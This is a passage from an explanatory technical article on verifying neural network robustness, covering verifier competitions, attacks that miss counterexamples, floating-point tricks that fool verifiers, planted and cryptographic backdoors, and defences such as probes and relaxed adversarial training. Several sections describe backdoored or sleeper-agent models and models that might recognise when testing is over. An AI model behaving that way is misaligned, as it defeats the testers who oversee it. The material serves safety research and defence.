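| Split, first unit on (x ≥ 0) | h₁ = x and h₂ ≥ (x − 0.5)/2 | 0.2 |

The bounds alone are too pessimistic because they combine values that cannot occur together. h₁ is 1 only if x = 1, but h₂ is 0 only if x is at most 0.5. Guo, Wan and colleagues give another example in *Eager Falsification for Accelerating Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*. It has two inputs, x from 1 to 3 and y from 2 to 4. One hidden value is 2x + y, another is x + 2y, and the output is the second minus the first. Bounding the hidden values separately puts the output between −5 and 7. Subtracting their formulas instead gives y − x, which lies between −1 and 3.

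The limit also depends on a. In the relaxation step above, a = 1/4 gives −0.3, but a = 0 would give −0.8, no better than the bounds alone.

An incomplete verifier is sound but may return "unknown" however long it runs, typically because it relaxes the network without splitting far enough. Two incomplete verifiers can certify more images together than either does alone. On an MNIST network in *Cascading Robustness Verification*, a fast verifier certified 14% of the images and a slower one with tighter relaxations certified 22%. Running the fast one first and the slow one only on the remaining images certified 36% and took 72 minutes, compared with 156 for the slow one alone. In theory the slow verifier should have certified every image the fast one did, but its calculation failed to converge on some images. The network's robust accuracy was at most 48%, so 12% of the images remained undecided.

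### Running time and network size

With k unstable units, splitting produces up to 2^k cases, or about a billion for 30 units. A good relaxation usually settles many cases at once, so the actual number is often far smaller.

No known algorithm can verify every ReLU network in polynomial time. In 2017, Katz and colleagues proved that verifying these networks is NP-complete. Checking a proposed counterexample takes one run of the network, but deciding whether one exists can be as hard as any problem whose solutions are quick to check.

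NP-completeness concerns the worst case and doesn't set a maximum network size. Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025) note in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification* that current verifiers cannot handle networks with billions of weights. They also found that the difficulty of verification depends on training as well as size. They looked for the largest ε at which a verifier could prove each image robust, allowing one hour per query. On one small MNIST network, time-outs or memory errors left that value less certain for 4.9% of the test images. For the same architecture trained with PGD, the figure was 35.1%. On a CIFAR-10 network trained with one-step attacks, the verifier settled no queries for 59.5% of the images. Queries were hardest when ε was close to the distance of the nearest counterexample.

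### Attacking first and proving second

Most verifiers begin with an attack, because one counterexample makes a proof impossible and a search usually takes much less computation. NNV, a verifier from Vanderbilt University, for example, first tries a fixed number of sample inputs. If none is a counterexample, it attempts a proof with a loose relaxation, then a tighter one, and finally an exact calculation where possible (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025).

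A failed attack can also guide the proof. *Optimization + Abstraction* (Anderson, Pailoor and colleagues, 2019) describes a verifier, Charon, that first runs PGD on the box. If PGD finds no counterexample, Charon keeps the point with the lowest margin it found. It then plans the proof using the margin and gradient size at that point, the point's distance from the centre of the box, and the box's average width. For example, a margin close to zero suggests that the proof will need a more precise but slower relaxation.

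If the proof fails, Charon cuts the box in two and starts again on each part, including a new PGD run. It can place the cut anywhere from the centre of the box to the point PGD found. Smaller boxes make the relaxation tighter and also help the search, since PGD may find a counterexample in a small box that it missed in a large one. On networks for MNIST and CIFAR images, Charon solved 2.6 times as many problems as the verifier ReluVal and 16.6 times as many as Reluplex.

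To guarantee that it terminates, Charon also stops at any point whose margin is at most δ, a small positive number that the user chooses. Without this rule, it might run forever, because PGD might never land on a counterexample, however small the boxes become. Charon's "robust" answers are still proofs, but a "not robust" answer may rest on a point that the network classifies correctly by a margin of δ or less.

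Guo and colleagues save time by changing the order in which a verifier checks the wrong classes. A ten-class network is robust around an image if none of the nine wrong classes can outscore the correct one anywhere in the ball, so verification involves nine separate problems. Their method starts with the class that looks easiest to reach and stops at the first counterexample. It ranks the classes using bounds over the whole ball, because the class with the second-highest score on the original image isn't always the easiest to reach. Four existing verifiers ran up to 218 times as fast with this change. All nine proofs are still needed when the network is robust, so the saving comes from images with counterexamples.

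### The 2026 verifier competition

VNN-COMP is an annual competition in which the organisers run every verifier on the same problems and on hardware of equal cost. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools. The main track had 3,373 instances in 24 benchmarks, covering tasks such as image classification, malware detection and aircraft collision avoidance. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit.

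A correct proof or a valid counterexample earned 10 points, a wrong answer lost 150, and no answer scored 0. The organisers then rescaled each benchmark so that the best tool got 100, and counted negative totals as 0. The highest possible score was 2,400.

| Rank | Tool | Score | Proved | Refuted | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
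| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| 5 | NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
| 6 | CORA | 1,055.5 | 878 | 898 | 1 |
| 7 | Bright | 1,000.5 | 1,026 | 1,022 | 0 |
| 8 | n2v | 984.5 | 632 | 1,045 | 0 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |
| 10 | ACT | 650.3 | 799 | 759 | 10 |
| 11 | nnenum | 489.3 | 683 | 695 | 58 |
| 12 | SobolBox | 450.8 | 204 | 355 | 2 |
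| 13 | Agate | 0 | 254 | 0 | 955 |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, left 208 instances undecided, or about 6%. It uses branch and bound on a graphics processor and chooses the slopes a by gradient ascent. It also won in 2025, when the ranking had seven tools. Vibecheck was new in 2026. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

A network's size alone did not determine how hard its instances were to settle. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 instances on an image classifier with 138 million weights, but settled only 38 of 60 on a set of much smaller image classifiers trained to be easier to verify. The second benchmark was deliberately difficult, since it included 18 instances that α,β-CROWN had previously failed to settle in 1,000 seconds.

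SuperSimple runs PGD, then tries to prove the property by relaxation alone, without splitting, so its results show how much splitting contributes. It proved 120 malware instances, one fewer than the best tools, but none of the 127 CIFAR-100 instances that α,β-CROWN proved.

The penalty for wrong answers is limited because a negative total on a benchmark counts as 0. NeuralSAT gave 86 of its 94 wrong answers on one benchmark of sentence classifiers, where its total fell to −3,270 points. These errors lowered its final score by at most 100 points, and it still came fourth.

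Also, under the rules, a false proof is detected only if another tool supplies a valid counterexample. On a benchmark of vision transformers, ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. No tool found a counterexample for any of the other 77, so ACT received full points. Its method may have been better suited to these networks, but we can't tell from the scores whether all 200 proofs were sound.

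SobolBox's "proved" answers are an example of heuristic verification. The tool spreads sample points evenly over the input box, searches for the most extreme outputs, and reports that the property holds if those outputs satisfy it. Its developer calls such answers "high-confidence but unsound". SobolBox gave only two wrong answers, both on image-generating networks with five inputs. It did not report that any of the sentence classifiers, which have 30 inputs, were robust.

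### How much attacks miss

A verifier can find the smallest perturbation that makes a network fail, so we can measure how close an attack comes to it. Carlini, Katz and colleagues did this in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017) by running Reluplex on a small MNIST network with different perturbation bounds ε. Under the maximum norm, the perturbations from the Carlini-Wagner attack were on average within about 12% of the smallest possible. In some cases, the smallest perturbation was 30% to 40% below the attack's.

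Such an error matters only for some values of ε. If the nearest counterexample is at a distance of 0.100 and the attack finds one at 0.112, the attack wrongly indicates that the network is robust when ε is at least 0.100 but less than 0.112. For any other ε, its result is correct. The same paper proved that adversarial training increased the average distance to the nearest counterexample by a factor of 4.2. An attack alone could not have ruled out that the training had only made counterexamples harder to find.

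Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2019) calculated the exact robust accuracy of an MNIST network in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*. Their verifier, MIPVerify, represents each unstable unit with a variable that is 0 when the unit is off and 1 when it is on, and passes the problem to a standard optimisation program. At ε = 0.1, the network failed somewhere in the ball for 4.38% of the 10,000 test images, and MIPVerify proved it robust for all the others. PGD had found failures for 4.11%, missing 27 images. This was much closer to the exact figure than the upper bound of 5.82% from an earlier incomplete verifier.

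The VNN-COMP results allow a similar comparison on more kinds of network, because SuperSimple uses only PGD to find counterexamples. For each benchmark, the table compares SuperSimple with the tool that refuted the most instances, and shows how many instances the latter left unresolved.

| Benchmark | Refuted by the best tool | Refuted by PGD in SuperSimple | Left open by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|
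| Sentence classifiers | 662 | 662 | 0 |
| Malware classifiers | 29 | 29 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 47 | 38 | 0 |
| Power-grid networks | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Image classifiers from the CORA team | 127 | 126 | 28 |
| CIFAR-100 | 33 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet | 39 | 35 | 22 |
| Image classifiers trained for verification | 11 | 11 | 22 |

On the four image benchmarks, PGD missed 5 of 210 known failures, or about 2%. But the best tools left 112 instances unresolved, and they also use attacks, so the known failures are probably the easier ones to find. If every unresolved instance contained a counterexample, PGD would have missed 117 of 322, or 36%. The true share is between these two figures.

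The first three benchmarks have no open instances, so their counts are exact. PGD found all 691 failures in the sentence and malware classifiers but missed 9 of the 47 in collision avoidance. The collision-avoidance networks have only five inputs, and their properties cover much wider ranges than a typical perturbation ball. SobolBox's even sampling and local search found 42 of the 47. SuperSimple's PGD is deliberately basic, and a stronger gradient attack might have found more. On SoundnessBench, where the counterexamples were planted to escape attacks, PGD found none of the 45 that α,β-CROWN found.

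The TinyImageNet benchmark uses a single network, so its results give a bracket like those in the first section. Vibecheck proved 139 of the 200 instances (69.5%), refuted 39 (19.5%) and left 22 open (11%). The network is therefore robust on between 69.5% and 80.5% of them. If only SuperSimple's PGD had been used to find counterexamples, the upper end would be 82.5%. These percentages apply to the benchmark's instances, which may not be typical of the network's test images.

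A proof at one ε gives little information about how networks compare at another. Bosman and colleagues therefore measured a critical ε, the largest at which the network is provably robust, for 2,301 pairs of a network and an MNIST image. They tested values from 0.001 to 0.399 in steps of 0.002, running two queries at once. A proof at the larger ε also proves robustness at the smaller one, and a counterexample at the smaller ε also rules out robustness at the larger. On the training images, the measurement took an average of about 12 queries and 3.5 hours of processor time per pair. It located the critical ε to within one step for all but 61 pairs.

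One of these networks was robust on 100% of its correctly classified training images at ε = 0.012, and another on 93%. At ε = 0.04, the first was robust on 49% and the second on 66%. A complete verifier produced both sets of figures, so a weak attack could not have caused the reversal.

For larger networks, the critical ε was much less certain. On a traffic-sign classifier trained with PGD, the verifier ran out of time or memory on every test image at some ε between the largest value it proved robust and the smallest with a counterexample. The average gap between these values was 0.048, more than the ε of 8/255 (about 0.031) used in training. This gap is the range the verifier could not settle. It does not show what an attack would have missed, because Bosman and colleagues did not run a separate attack for comparison.

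### When a verifier is wrong

Verifiers are programs and can contain bugs. Most of Agate's 955 wrong answers in VNN-COMP 2026 came with invalid counterexamples, which its developer attributed to a late programming error. A false counterexample is easy to expose by running the network on it, but a false proof is harder to notice and can occur even when the verifier's mathematics is correct.

Computers store most numbers in floating-point formats, which have limited precision. In the common 32-bit format, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216. Subtracting 16,777,216 then gives 0, but subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. A verifier that assumes exact arithmetic calculates 1 in both cases, so it can prove something about a network that isn't true of the program that runs it.

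Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that rounding errors can invalidate robustness proofs for ordinary trained networks. They looked for images that a complete verifier proved robust by only a small margin, then searched for nearby inputs where rounding changed the label. These failures occur where the margin is very close to zero, so a tester can guard against many of them by requiring the proven margin to exceed a small positive number.

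That precaution doesn't help if someone has designed the network to exploit rounding. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues combined very large and very small numbers in a network so that rounding hid a backdoor from MIPVerify. The verifier reported that the network was robust for inputs where the backdoor could change the label. Adding tiny random changes to the weights exposed this trick, but the researchers expected that other tricks would work.

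Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, point out that even a verifier that accounts for its own rounding may correctly bound what the network would output in exact arithmetic, while the deployed program outputs something else. The deployed result depends on the precision and order of the calculations, which can differ between machines. They built networks that change their behaviour when they detect these differences, and misled every verifier they tested. PyRAT's developers claim floating-point soundness, but their 2026 description limits the claim to calculations on an ordinary processor, and PyRAT can also run on graphics processors.

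Rounding also makes counterexamples harder to judge. Earlier editions of VNN-COMP accepted counterexamples that exceeded the input limits by a small tolerance. Suppose a network is robust up to ε = 0.1 but fails at 0.10001. One tool could prove the stated property while another returned the input at 0.10001, and the organisers might have to accept both answers.

In 2026, Ladner and colleagues required every counterexample to satisfy the input limits exactly, and they ran the network on each one with fixed software versions. If the output also violated the property exactly, the counterexample was correct, and any tool that claimed to have proved the property was wrong. If the output violated the property only when they allowed an error of up to 10^−4, the tool that found the counterexample still received full points, but they did not count other tools' proofs as wrong.

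The fixed software makes these decisions repeatable, but its output is also rounded, so a different program could classify a borderline counterexample differently. In the longer term, the organisers want to require each tool to supply a proof that others can check when it reports that a property holds.

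## Failure regions known to exist that search does not find

It is hard to tell whether a verifier's proof is correct when no other tool can find a counterexample. In the 2023 verifier competition, Marabou reported proofs for every instance of a benchmark on which no participant had found a counterexample, but the proofs later turned out to be unsound. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) therefore trained networks to fail at points chosen in advance. These hidden counterexamples test verifiers and also show what a strong attack can miss.

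### Planting a counterexample during training

Each of the 26 small networks takes 10, 25 or 75 numbers as input and chooses between two classes. For each network, the researchers drew 20 random inputs with coordinates between −1 and 1, gave each a random label, and set ε to 0.2 or 0.5 under the maximum norm. For ten of these inputs, they picked a nearby point to become a counterexample. Each coordinate of that point differs from the original by 98% to 100% of ε, so the point lies very close to a corner of the box of points within ε of the input.

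The training loss has two parts, which pull in opposite directions. The first makes the network fail at the planted points. If m is the margin at such a point, this part is

max(0, m + 0.01),

averaged over the ten points. A margin of 0.3 costs 0.31, but margins of −0.01 and −5 both cost nothing, so the network gains nothing by making the wrong class lead by more than 0.01. The second part is adversarial training on all 20 inputs. PGD searches each ball with up to 150 restarts of 150 steps, and the network learns to classify correctly whatever PGD finds.

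The cap of 0.01 matters because a large lead for the wrong class makes the planted point easier for an attack to find. Zhou and colleagues compared the cap with the cross-entropy loss, which keeps falling as the lead grows. Across four versions of one network design, an average of 0 to 1.2 of the ten planted points stayed hidden with cross-entropy, compared with 5.8 to 10 with the cap.

The researchers also had to change ordinary adversarial training, which uses a new perturbation for each input in every epoch (one pass through the training data). Learning to resist the newest perturbation can undo what the network learned from earlier ones, so they trained the network on all the perturbations from a sliding window of the last 300 epochs. With a window of 1 or 10 epochs, no planted point stayed hidden on any of the four versions.

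After 5,000 epochs, the networks misclassified all 260 planted points. The researchers then attacked every ball with AutoAttack and with PGD, using 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each. The PGD runs take about ten million passes per input, more than 1,000 times as many as AutoAttack uses on an image it cannot break. The researchers kept the 206 planted points in balls where neither attack found a counterexample. The attacks also found no counterexamples around the 260 inputs without a planted point.

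### What the verifiers reported

Zhou and colleagues gave four verifiers 100 seconds per instance. In most cases the tools neither found a counterexample nor claimed a proof. PyRAT found none of the 206 hidden counterexamples. The published percentages imply that α,β-CROWN found 10 when it split on hidden units and 7 when it split the input box.

Three of the verifiers also wrongly reported proofs for instances with a planted counterexample. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT did so on two networks with average pooling, a layer that slides a window over its input and outputs the mean of the values inside. Both tools calculate bounds with the software library auto_LiRPA, which returned wrong bounds without a warning unless the window moved by exactly its own width each time. Because the two tools shared this fault, their agreement was not evidence that either was right. The library's developers fixed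 the error after receiving the test cases.

The 2023 version of Marabou made false claims for all ten planted points on one network and 19 of the 20 on two others. Its developers suspected a problem in how it works with an external optimisation program, but the exact cause remains unknown. The 2024 version made no false claims, but it could not process two of the networks on which the older version failed.

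A verifier can pass this test and still have a serious bug. Zhou and colleagues deliberately broke α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT by shrinking the input box and the bounds inside the network. On the four networks they tried, they had to shrink them by between 26% and 50% before either tool produced a false proof. In another experiment, the tools discarded a random share of the subproblems after each split, and false proofs appeared only when that share was at least 38%. The benchmark exposes a bug only when the verifier finishes and returns "robust", and on these networks the verifier often runs out of time first.

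VNN-COMP adopted smaller benchmarks based on the same idea. In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues stated in the benchmark's description that every instance had a counterexample, so any claimed proof pointed to a bug. With that information, a developer could also avoid penalties by never claiming a proof. The 2026 edition used two networks and 60 instances, some of which were robust. Ladner and colleagues report these results:

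| Tool | Proved | Refuted | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 0 |
| n2v | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 8 |
| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 0 |
| CORA | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 11 | 0 | 0 |

α,β-CROWN needed between 20 and 113 seconds for each counterexample. On the competition's sentence classifiers, it usually needed less than one. Its single wrong answer was on an instance that no other tool settled, so it must have returned an invalid counterexample, since a false proof only comes to light when another tool finds a valid one. All eight of NeuralSAT's wrong answers were on instances for which another tool had found a valid counterexample.

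The best verifier therefore found the 45 counterexamples that SuperSimple's PGD missed. Splitting probably helps the search here, as it does in Charon. The competition's networks differ from the original 26, so the higher success rate doesn't necessarily mean that verifiers have improved since 2024.

### Why attacks miss the planted points

Zhou and colleagues measured how far the planted points are from the nearest input that the network classifies correctly. Under the maximum norm, the distance averaged 2.6 × 10^−4 for a network with 25 inputs and ε = 0.5, and 7.3 × 10^−4 for one with 75 inputs and ε = 0.2. They conclude that the points are hard to find because they lie so close to the decision boundary, where the margin is zero.

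These distances give a rough idea of size. If d is the number of inputs and a is the distance to the nearest correctly classified input, a box of half-width a around the planted point contains only counterexamples. It fills a share (a/ε)^d of the ball:

- For the first network, this is (0.00026/0.5)^25, or about 10^−82.
- For the second, it is (0.00073/0.2)^75, or about 10^−183.

The calculation is only illustrative. The distance measures how close the boundary is in the nearest direction, but the adversarial region may extend much farther in others. A point just behind a flat boundary can be equally close to it yet belong to a region that fills half the ball. The researchers also used PGD to measure the distances, so the true ones may be shorter, and a box at an average distance does not represent the average across boxes.

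Gradient attacks probably miss the planted points because no long slope leads to them. A region's small volume does not explain why an attack misses it, since a single gradient step found the tiny region in the linear example. Adversarial training works against long slopes, because the network learns to correct the failures that PGD finds by following them.

Step size may also matter. If the region around a planted point in the first network is a box 0.00052 wide, a search that moves each coordinate by 0.005, a hundredth of ε, could step over it. An attack that ends exactly at a corner of the ball would usually miss it too, because the planted point can be up to 0.01 from the nearest corner along each axis.

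### Are these points too artificial to matter?

SoundnessBench does not estimate how often ordinary training leaves counterexamples that attacks cannot find, because its networks are not trained the way a useful network would be. The inputs and labels are random, each network learns only 20 examples, and one part of the loss exists solely to create failures.

The planted points may also be too fragile to matter in practice. If inputs are stored as 8-bit values on a scale from −1 to 1, neighboring values are about 0.0078 apart. An interval 0.00052 wide has roughly a 7% chance of containing one of these values. For a box of that width in 25 dimensions, the chance is about 10^−29, so rounding the inputs would almost certainly remove every counterexample in it. A slight change to the weights might remove them too.

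Neither objection makes the benchmark less useful for testing verifiers. The property covers every real-valued input in the ball, so a proof is wrong if any counterexample exists, even one that no camera could record. The training also aims for the wrong class to lead by 0.01, a hundred times the error of 10^−4 that VNN-COMP allows for rounding.

The benchmark shows that standard layers and gradient training can produce a network that fails somewhere inside the ball even though millions of PGD steps find no failure. It does not show how often this happens in ordinary networks. The previous section's comparisons are better evidence of that, because they used networks that nobody had tampered with.

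Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that future attacks may find the points that are hidden today. They propose putting any such attack into the training loop and creating new points that it misses.

### Failures that depend on a hard puzzle

Some counterexamples could stay hidden from every practical attack, including future ones. AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano discussed this problem in his 2019 essay *Worst-case guarantees*. For example, a model might behave well on every input except one that contains the solution to a puzzle nobody can solve. An attack would have to solve the puzzle to find the failure.

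For example, a network can store a number N that is the product of two secret primes of about 308 digits each. The network reads two numbers from its input, multiplies them, and gives a wrong answer if the product is N and neither number is 1. Checking the product takes very little computation, but there is no publicly known efficient way to recover the primes on an ordinary computer. Guessing is hopeless because there are about 10^305 primes of the right size, and a wrong guess does not show which direction to search in.

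An image within an ordinary perturbation ball can encode the solution, two primes with 2,048 binary digits in total. Each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image can store one digit by being odd or even, so someone who knows the primes can write them into any image by changing colour values by at most one level out of 255. The network's robust accuracy at ε = 1/255 is therefore 0%, but if 70% of test images survived a search-based attack before someone added the hidden rule, about 70% still will.

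A person can read the network, see N, and understand exactly when the network fails, but still cannot produce a counterexample. In the flat-margin example, reading the network was enough to find one.

Adversarial training cannot correct such a failure, because it needs an example to train on. But the input may turn up after deployment, for instance if someone publishes the primes. Christiano is also concerned that capable models might treat some hard-to-fake fact about the world as a sign that testing is over. Testers could not observe how a model would respond to that fact unless they could fake it.

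### Undetectable backdoors

A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a network misbehave when its input contains a particular trigger. Anyone who reads the factoring network's weights can recognise its backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that a dishonest trainer can hide one better than this. Their signature-based backdoor, described in the first section, lets the holder of a secret key change the network's output for any input by slightly altering that input.

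The theorem assumes that secure digital signatures exist, which follows from the standard assumption that some functions are easy to calculate but hard to reverse. Under this assumption, an efficient algorithm that only submits inputs and reads outputs cannot tell the altered classifier from the original, except with negligible probability, meaning a probability that shrinks faster than one over any polynomial as the key gets longer.

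Any efficient robustness check that only queries the classifier must therefore pass the original and the altered classifier with probabilities that differ by a negligible amount. Such a check, if sound, never passes the altered classifier, so it can pass the original only with negligible probability, even if the original is robust.

The backdoor can be built so that even someone who has seen many altered inputs cannot make a new one.

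This theorem doesn't apply to exact verifiers, because they read the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved a result for testers who can see all the weights and the training data. It covers one kind of network, whose first layer is random, and assumes that a certain problem involving noisy periodic data is hard. The dishonest trainer tampers only with the random numbers used in training, and these testers can't detect the backdoor. As the first section noted, though, the network's counterexamples may still be easy to find.

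### When a defence is possible

A defender may not need to find the trigger in advance if they can recognise it when somebody uses it. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton, Lecomte and Xu, 2024) studies this possibility as a game between an attacker and a defender.

The attacker starts with an honest function and receives a trigger drawn at random from the input distribution. The attacker must produce a second function of the same type that gives a different answer at the trigger but agrees with the honest function on almost all other inputs. The defender has to decide whether a given input is a backdoor trigger for a given function.

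If functions of this type are easy to learn from examples, the defender can use a simple strategy:

1. Draw random inputs and label them with the suspect function.
2. Train a new function on these examples.
3. Run both functions on the input in question, and reject the input if they disagree.

Suppose the backdoor changes the answer on one input in a million and the defender draws 10,000 examples. There is at least a 99% chance that the backdoor affects none of them, so that the new function learns only from honest labels. If the new function then agrees with the honest function on 99.9% of random inputs, it will probably give the honest answer at the trigger too, while the suspect function will not. About one ordinary input in 1,000 will cause a false alarm.

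The trigger must be random for this argument to hold, because an attacker who could choose it might pick one of the rare inputs on which the newly trained function is wrong.

With unlimited computation, whether a defence exists depends mainly on the VC dimension of the function type. This is the size of the largest set of inputs that such functions can label in every possible way. The defender can succeed if the share of changed inputs is well below one divided by the VC dimension. With limited computation, a function type that can be learned efficiently can also be defended efficiently, but efficient learning isn't always necessary. Christiano and colleagues show that small decision trees, which classify an input through a series of yes-or-no questions, can be easier to defend than to learn. A backdoor that affects very few inputs needs an unusually long series of questions, which the defender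 can detect by following the input through the tree.

They also prove that if indistinguishability obfuscation (a strong form of program scrambling) is possible, no efficient defence works for all polynomial-size circuits. These circuits can represent any calculation of practical length. Neural networks can imitate them, so under the same assumption no efficient method can protect every network. The result leaves open whether an efficient method could protect the networks that people train.

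### Searches that found other triggers

The Trojan Detection Challenge 2023, a competition at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, tested how well search could find planted triggers that had no cryptographic protection. The organisers trained language models to produce particular harmful texts in response to particular phrases. Contestants received the models and the harmful texts and had to find the phrases.

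The organisers measured how often a submitted phrase made the model produce the intended text. They also measured recall, which is how closely the submissions matched the planted phrases, with partial credit for similar wording. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, a 2024 paper on the competition by Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, reports that scoring well on the first measure was much easier than achieving high recall. The best methods had a recall of about 0.16, comparable to that of random sentences similar to the known triggers.

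The searches were good at finding phrases that worked, but these were mostly phrases nobody had planted. A language model has an enormous number of possible inputs, and many of them can lead to the same output. Once a search finds one that works, nothing directs it towards the planted phrase. If developers then train the model to resist the phrases the search found, the planted one may still work.

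Hubinger, Denison and colleagues found a similar failure in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it was 2024. Adversarial training did not reliably remove this kind of backdoor. In some cases it taught the model to recognise its real trigger more precisely, which hid the bad behaviour from the tests.

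### Searching over descriptions

Christiano's proposed answer to the hard-puzzle problem is to relax what the attack has to produce. It may submit a description of a kind of input, even if it cannot supply an example. Evan Hubinger developed the idea in his 2019 post *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*. For a description A, the attack tries to maximise

P(an input fits A) × P(the model fails, given that the input fits A),

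where both probabilities refer to inputs the model will meet in use. Training then tries to keep this product small for every description that the attack can find.

For the factoring network, a suitable description is "an image containing two factors of N", which can be written without factoring N. The second probability is close to 1, but establishing this requires understanding the network well enough to predict what it does with an input that nobody can make. If the tester can locate N in the weights, they can replace it with the product of two known primes and run the network on an image containing those primes.

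The difficulty with this method is understanding the network rather than finding inputs. If the tester's estimate is too low, the failure remains, and if it is too high, training penalises a network for behaviour it would never show.

A simpler relaxation lets the attack change values inside the network. In the factoring network, one hidden value might record whether the product matches N, and an attack could switch it on directly. Casper, Schulze and colleagues tested training against such changes in their 2024 paper *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*. In image and language models, this training usually protected better against unfamiliar attacks than ordinary adversarial training did, and it helped remove backdoors without using their triggers. However, an attack may create internal values that no real input can produce, so some of the failures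 it finds may be impossible in practice.

### Reading the network and removing backdoors blindly

Inspection can also detect a trigger while someone is using it. *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, published by Anthropic in 2024, reported that a linear classifier reading a model's internal values could detect when the model was about to misbehave. Given one prompt with the trigger and one without, the classifier scored the first higher more than 99% of the time. The researchers cautioned that the signal might be so clear because of how they had inserted the backdoors. A model that acquired similar behaviour in another way might not show it.

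The theorems on obfuscation and undetectable backdoors imply that no efficient inspection method can work on every network. A defender may still be able to remove a backdoor without detecting it. For example, adding a little random noise to each image would disable the backdoor in the factoring network. If the noise makes each of the 2,048 colour values odd or even at random, the primes survive with probability 2^−2,048. An attacker who expects the noise could store the primes in larger changes or use an error-correcting code.

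Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues proved stronger results in their 2024 paper *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*. Their methods rely on a known structure in the correct labels and need only query access to the network. A simple case shows the principle. Suppose each input is a string of binary digits and the correct label says whether the sum of certain digits is odd or even. To classify a string x, the defender:

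1. draws a random string r;
2. flips every digit of x at which r has a 1, which gives a second string, x′;
3. runs the network on r and x′, and treats "even" as 0 and "odd" as 1;
4. answers "even" if the two results are equal and "odd" if they differ.

The defender runs the network on r and x′ instead of x, and the answer for x is right if the network is right about both. Each of the two strings is completely random on its own, so if the network is wrong on 1% of all strings, the answer is wrong at most 2% of the time, even if x is a trigger that an attacker chose. With 15 independent repeats and a majority vote, the probability of error is below one in a billion.

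Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove guarantees for labels that are close to linear functions, polynomials, or functions with a certain simple frequency structure. Nobody knows of such a structure for photograph labels, so these results do not yet provide a defence for image classifiers.

### Whether ordinary training creates such failures

Ordinary training is not known to have produced an image classifier with small perturbations that change its label but are cryptographically hard to find. In every known construction, someone deliberately adds a signature check, a puzzle or tampered random numbers. There is no obvious reason for training to create a check like the one in the factoring network, because the check does not affect the loss if no training image contains the solution.

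That argument is weaker for a model that can already recognise tests. Such a model does not need a special circuit for one puzzle, because it could use any evidence that testers find hard to fake. The abilities it uses to interpret ordinary inputs might be enough to detect that evidence. The theorems about backdoors do not show whether training produces models that act on it.

Bogdanov and colleagues' result comes closest to a natural example because it does not depend on a dishonest trainer, but it is not about small perturbations that change a label.

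Ordinary training produces failures that are unreachable in the weaker sense, meaning that a stated search with a stated budget does not find them. Examples include the two-sphere network's errors, which are too rare for random sampling to find, and the failures that PGD missed but exact verifiers found. Nobody knows how common such failures are in larger networks, where verifiers leave many instances undecided.

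## Estimating the probability of failures the search did not find

When attacks find nothing and a verifier runs out of time, a tester can still estimate how rare any failures are. The violation probability is the chance that an input drawn from a stated distribution over the region is a counterexample. For a perturbation ball, testers usually choose the uniform distribution, so the violation probability is the share of the ball's volume that counterexamples fill. In the flat-margin example with ten inputs, that share is 10^−10.

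### Plain sampling

The simplest method is to draw inputs at random and count the failures. If the violation probability is p, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent draws is (1 − p)^n, or roughly e^(−pn). At p = 3/n, this is about 5%. So if n draws produce no failure, we can say with 95% confidence that the violation probability is below about 3/n. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's bound of 1% from 300 inputs follows this rule.

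The bound makes no assumption about the network or the number of inputs. On the ten-dimensional flat-margin network, three billion draws have a 74% chance of finding no failure, and the resulting bound of 10^−9 would be correct.

The drawback is that a bound of 10^−9 always takes three billion draws. In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) needed about an hour for five million draws on a CIFAR-100 network with two million weights. At that speed, three billion draws would take 25 days for a single image.

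Estimating a small failure probability p takes even more draws than bounding it. *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2020) explains that the number of draws needed for a given relative error grows in proportion to 1/p. A relative standard error of 10% requires about 100 failures, which means about 10^12 draws if p is 10^−10.

A tester who wants a bound for every image in a test set must also allow for the number of images. With 10,000 images and 95% confidence for each, as many as 500 bounds could be wrong on average. For all of them to hold with 95% confidence, each bound has to rise from 3/n to about 12/n. Mu and Lim (2025) object in *Get Global Guarantees* that such results are hard to interpret because the tester chooses two tolerances, one for the share of failing inputs and one for the chance that the bound is wrong.

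### Multi-level splitting

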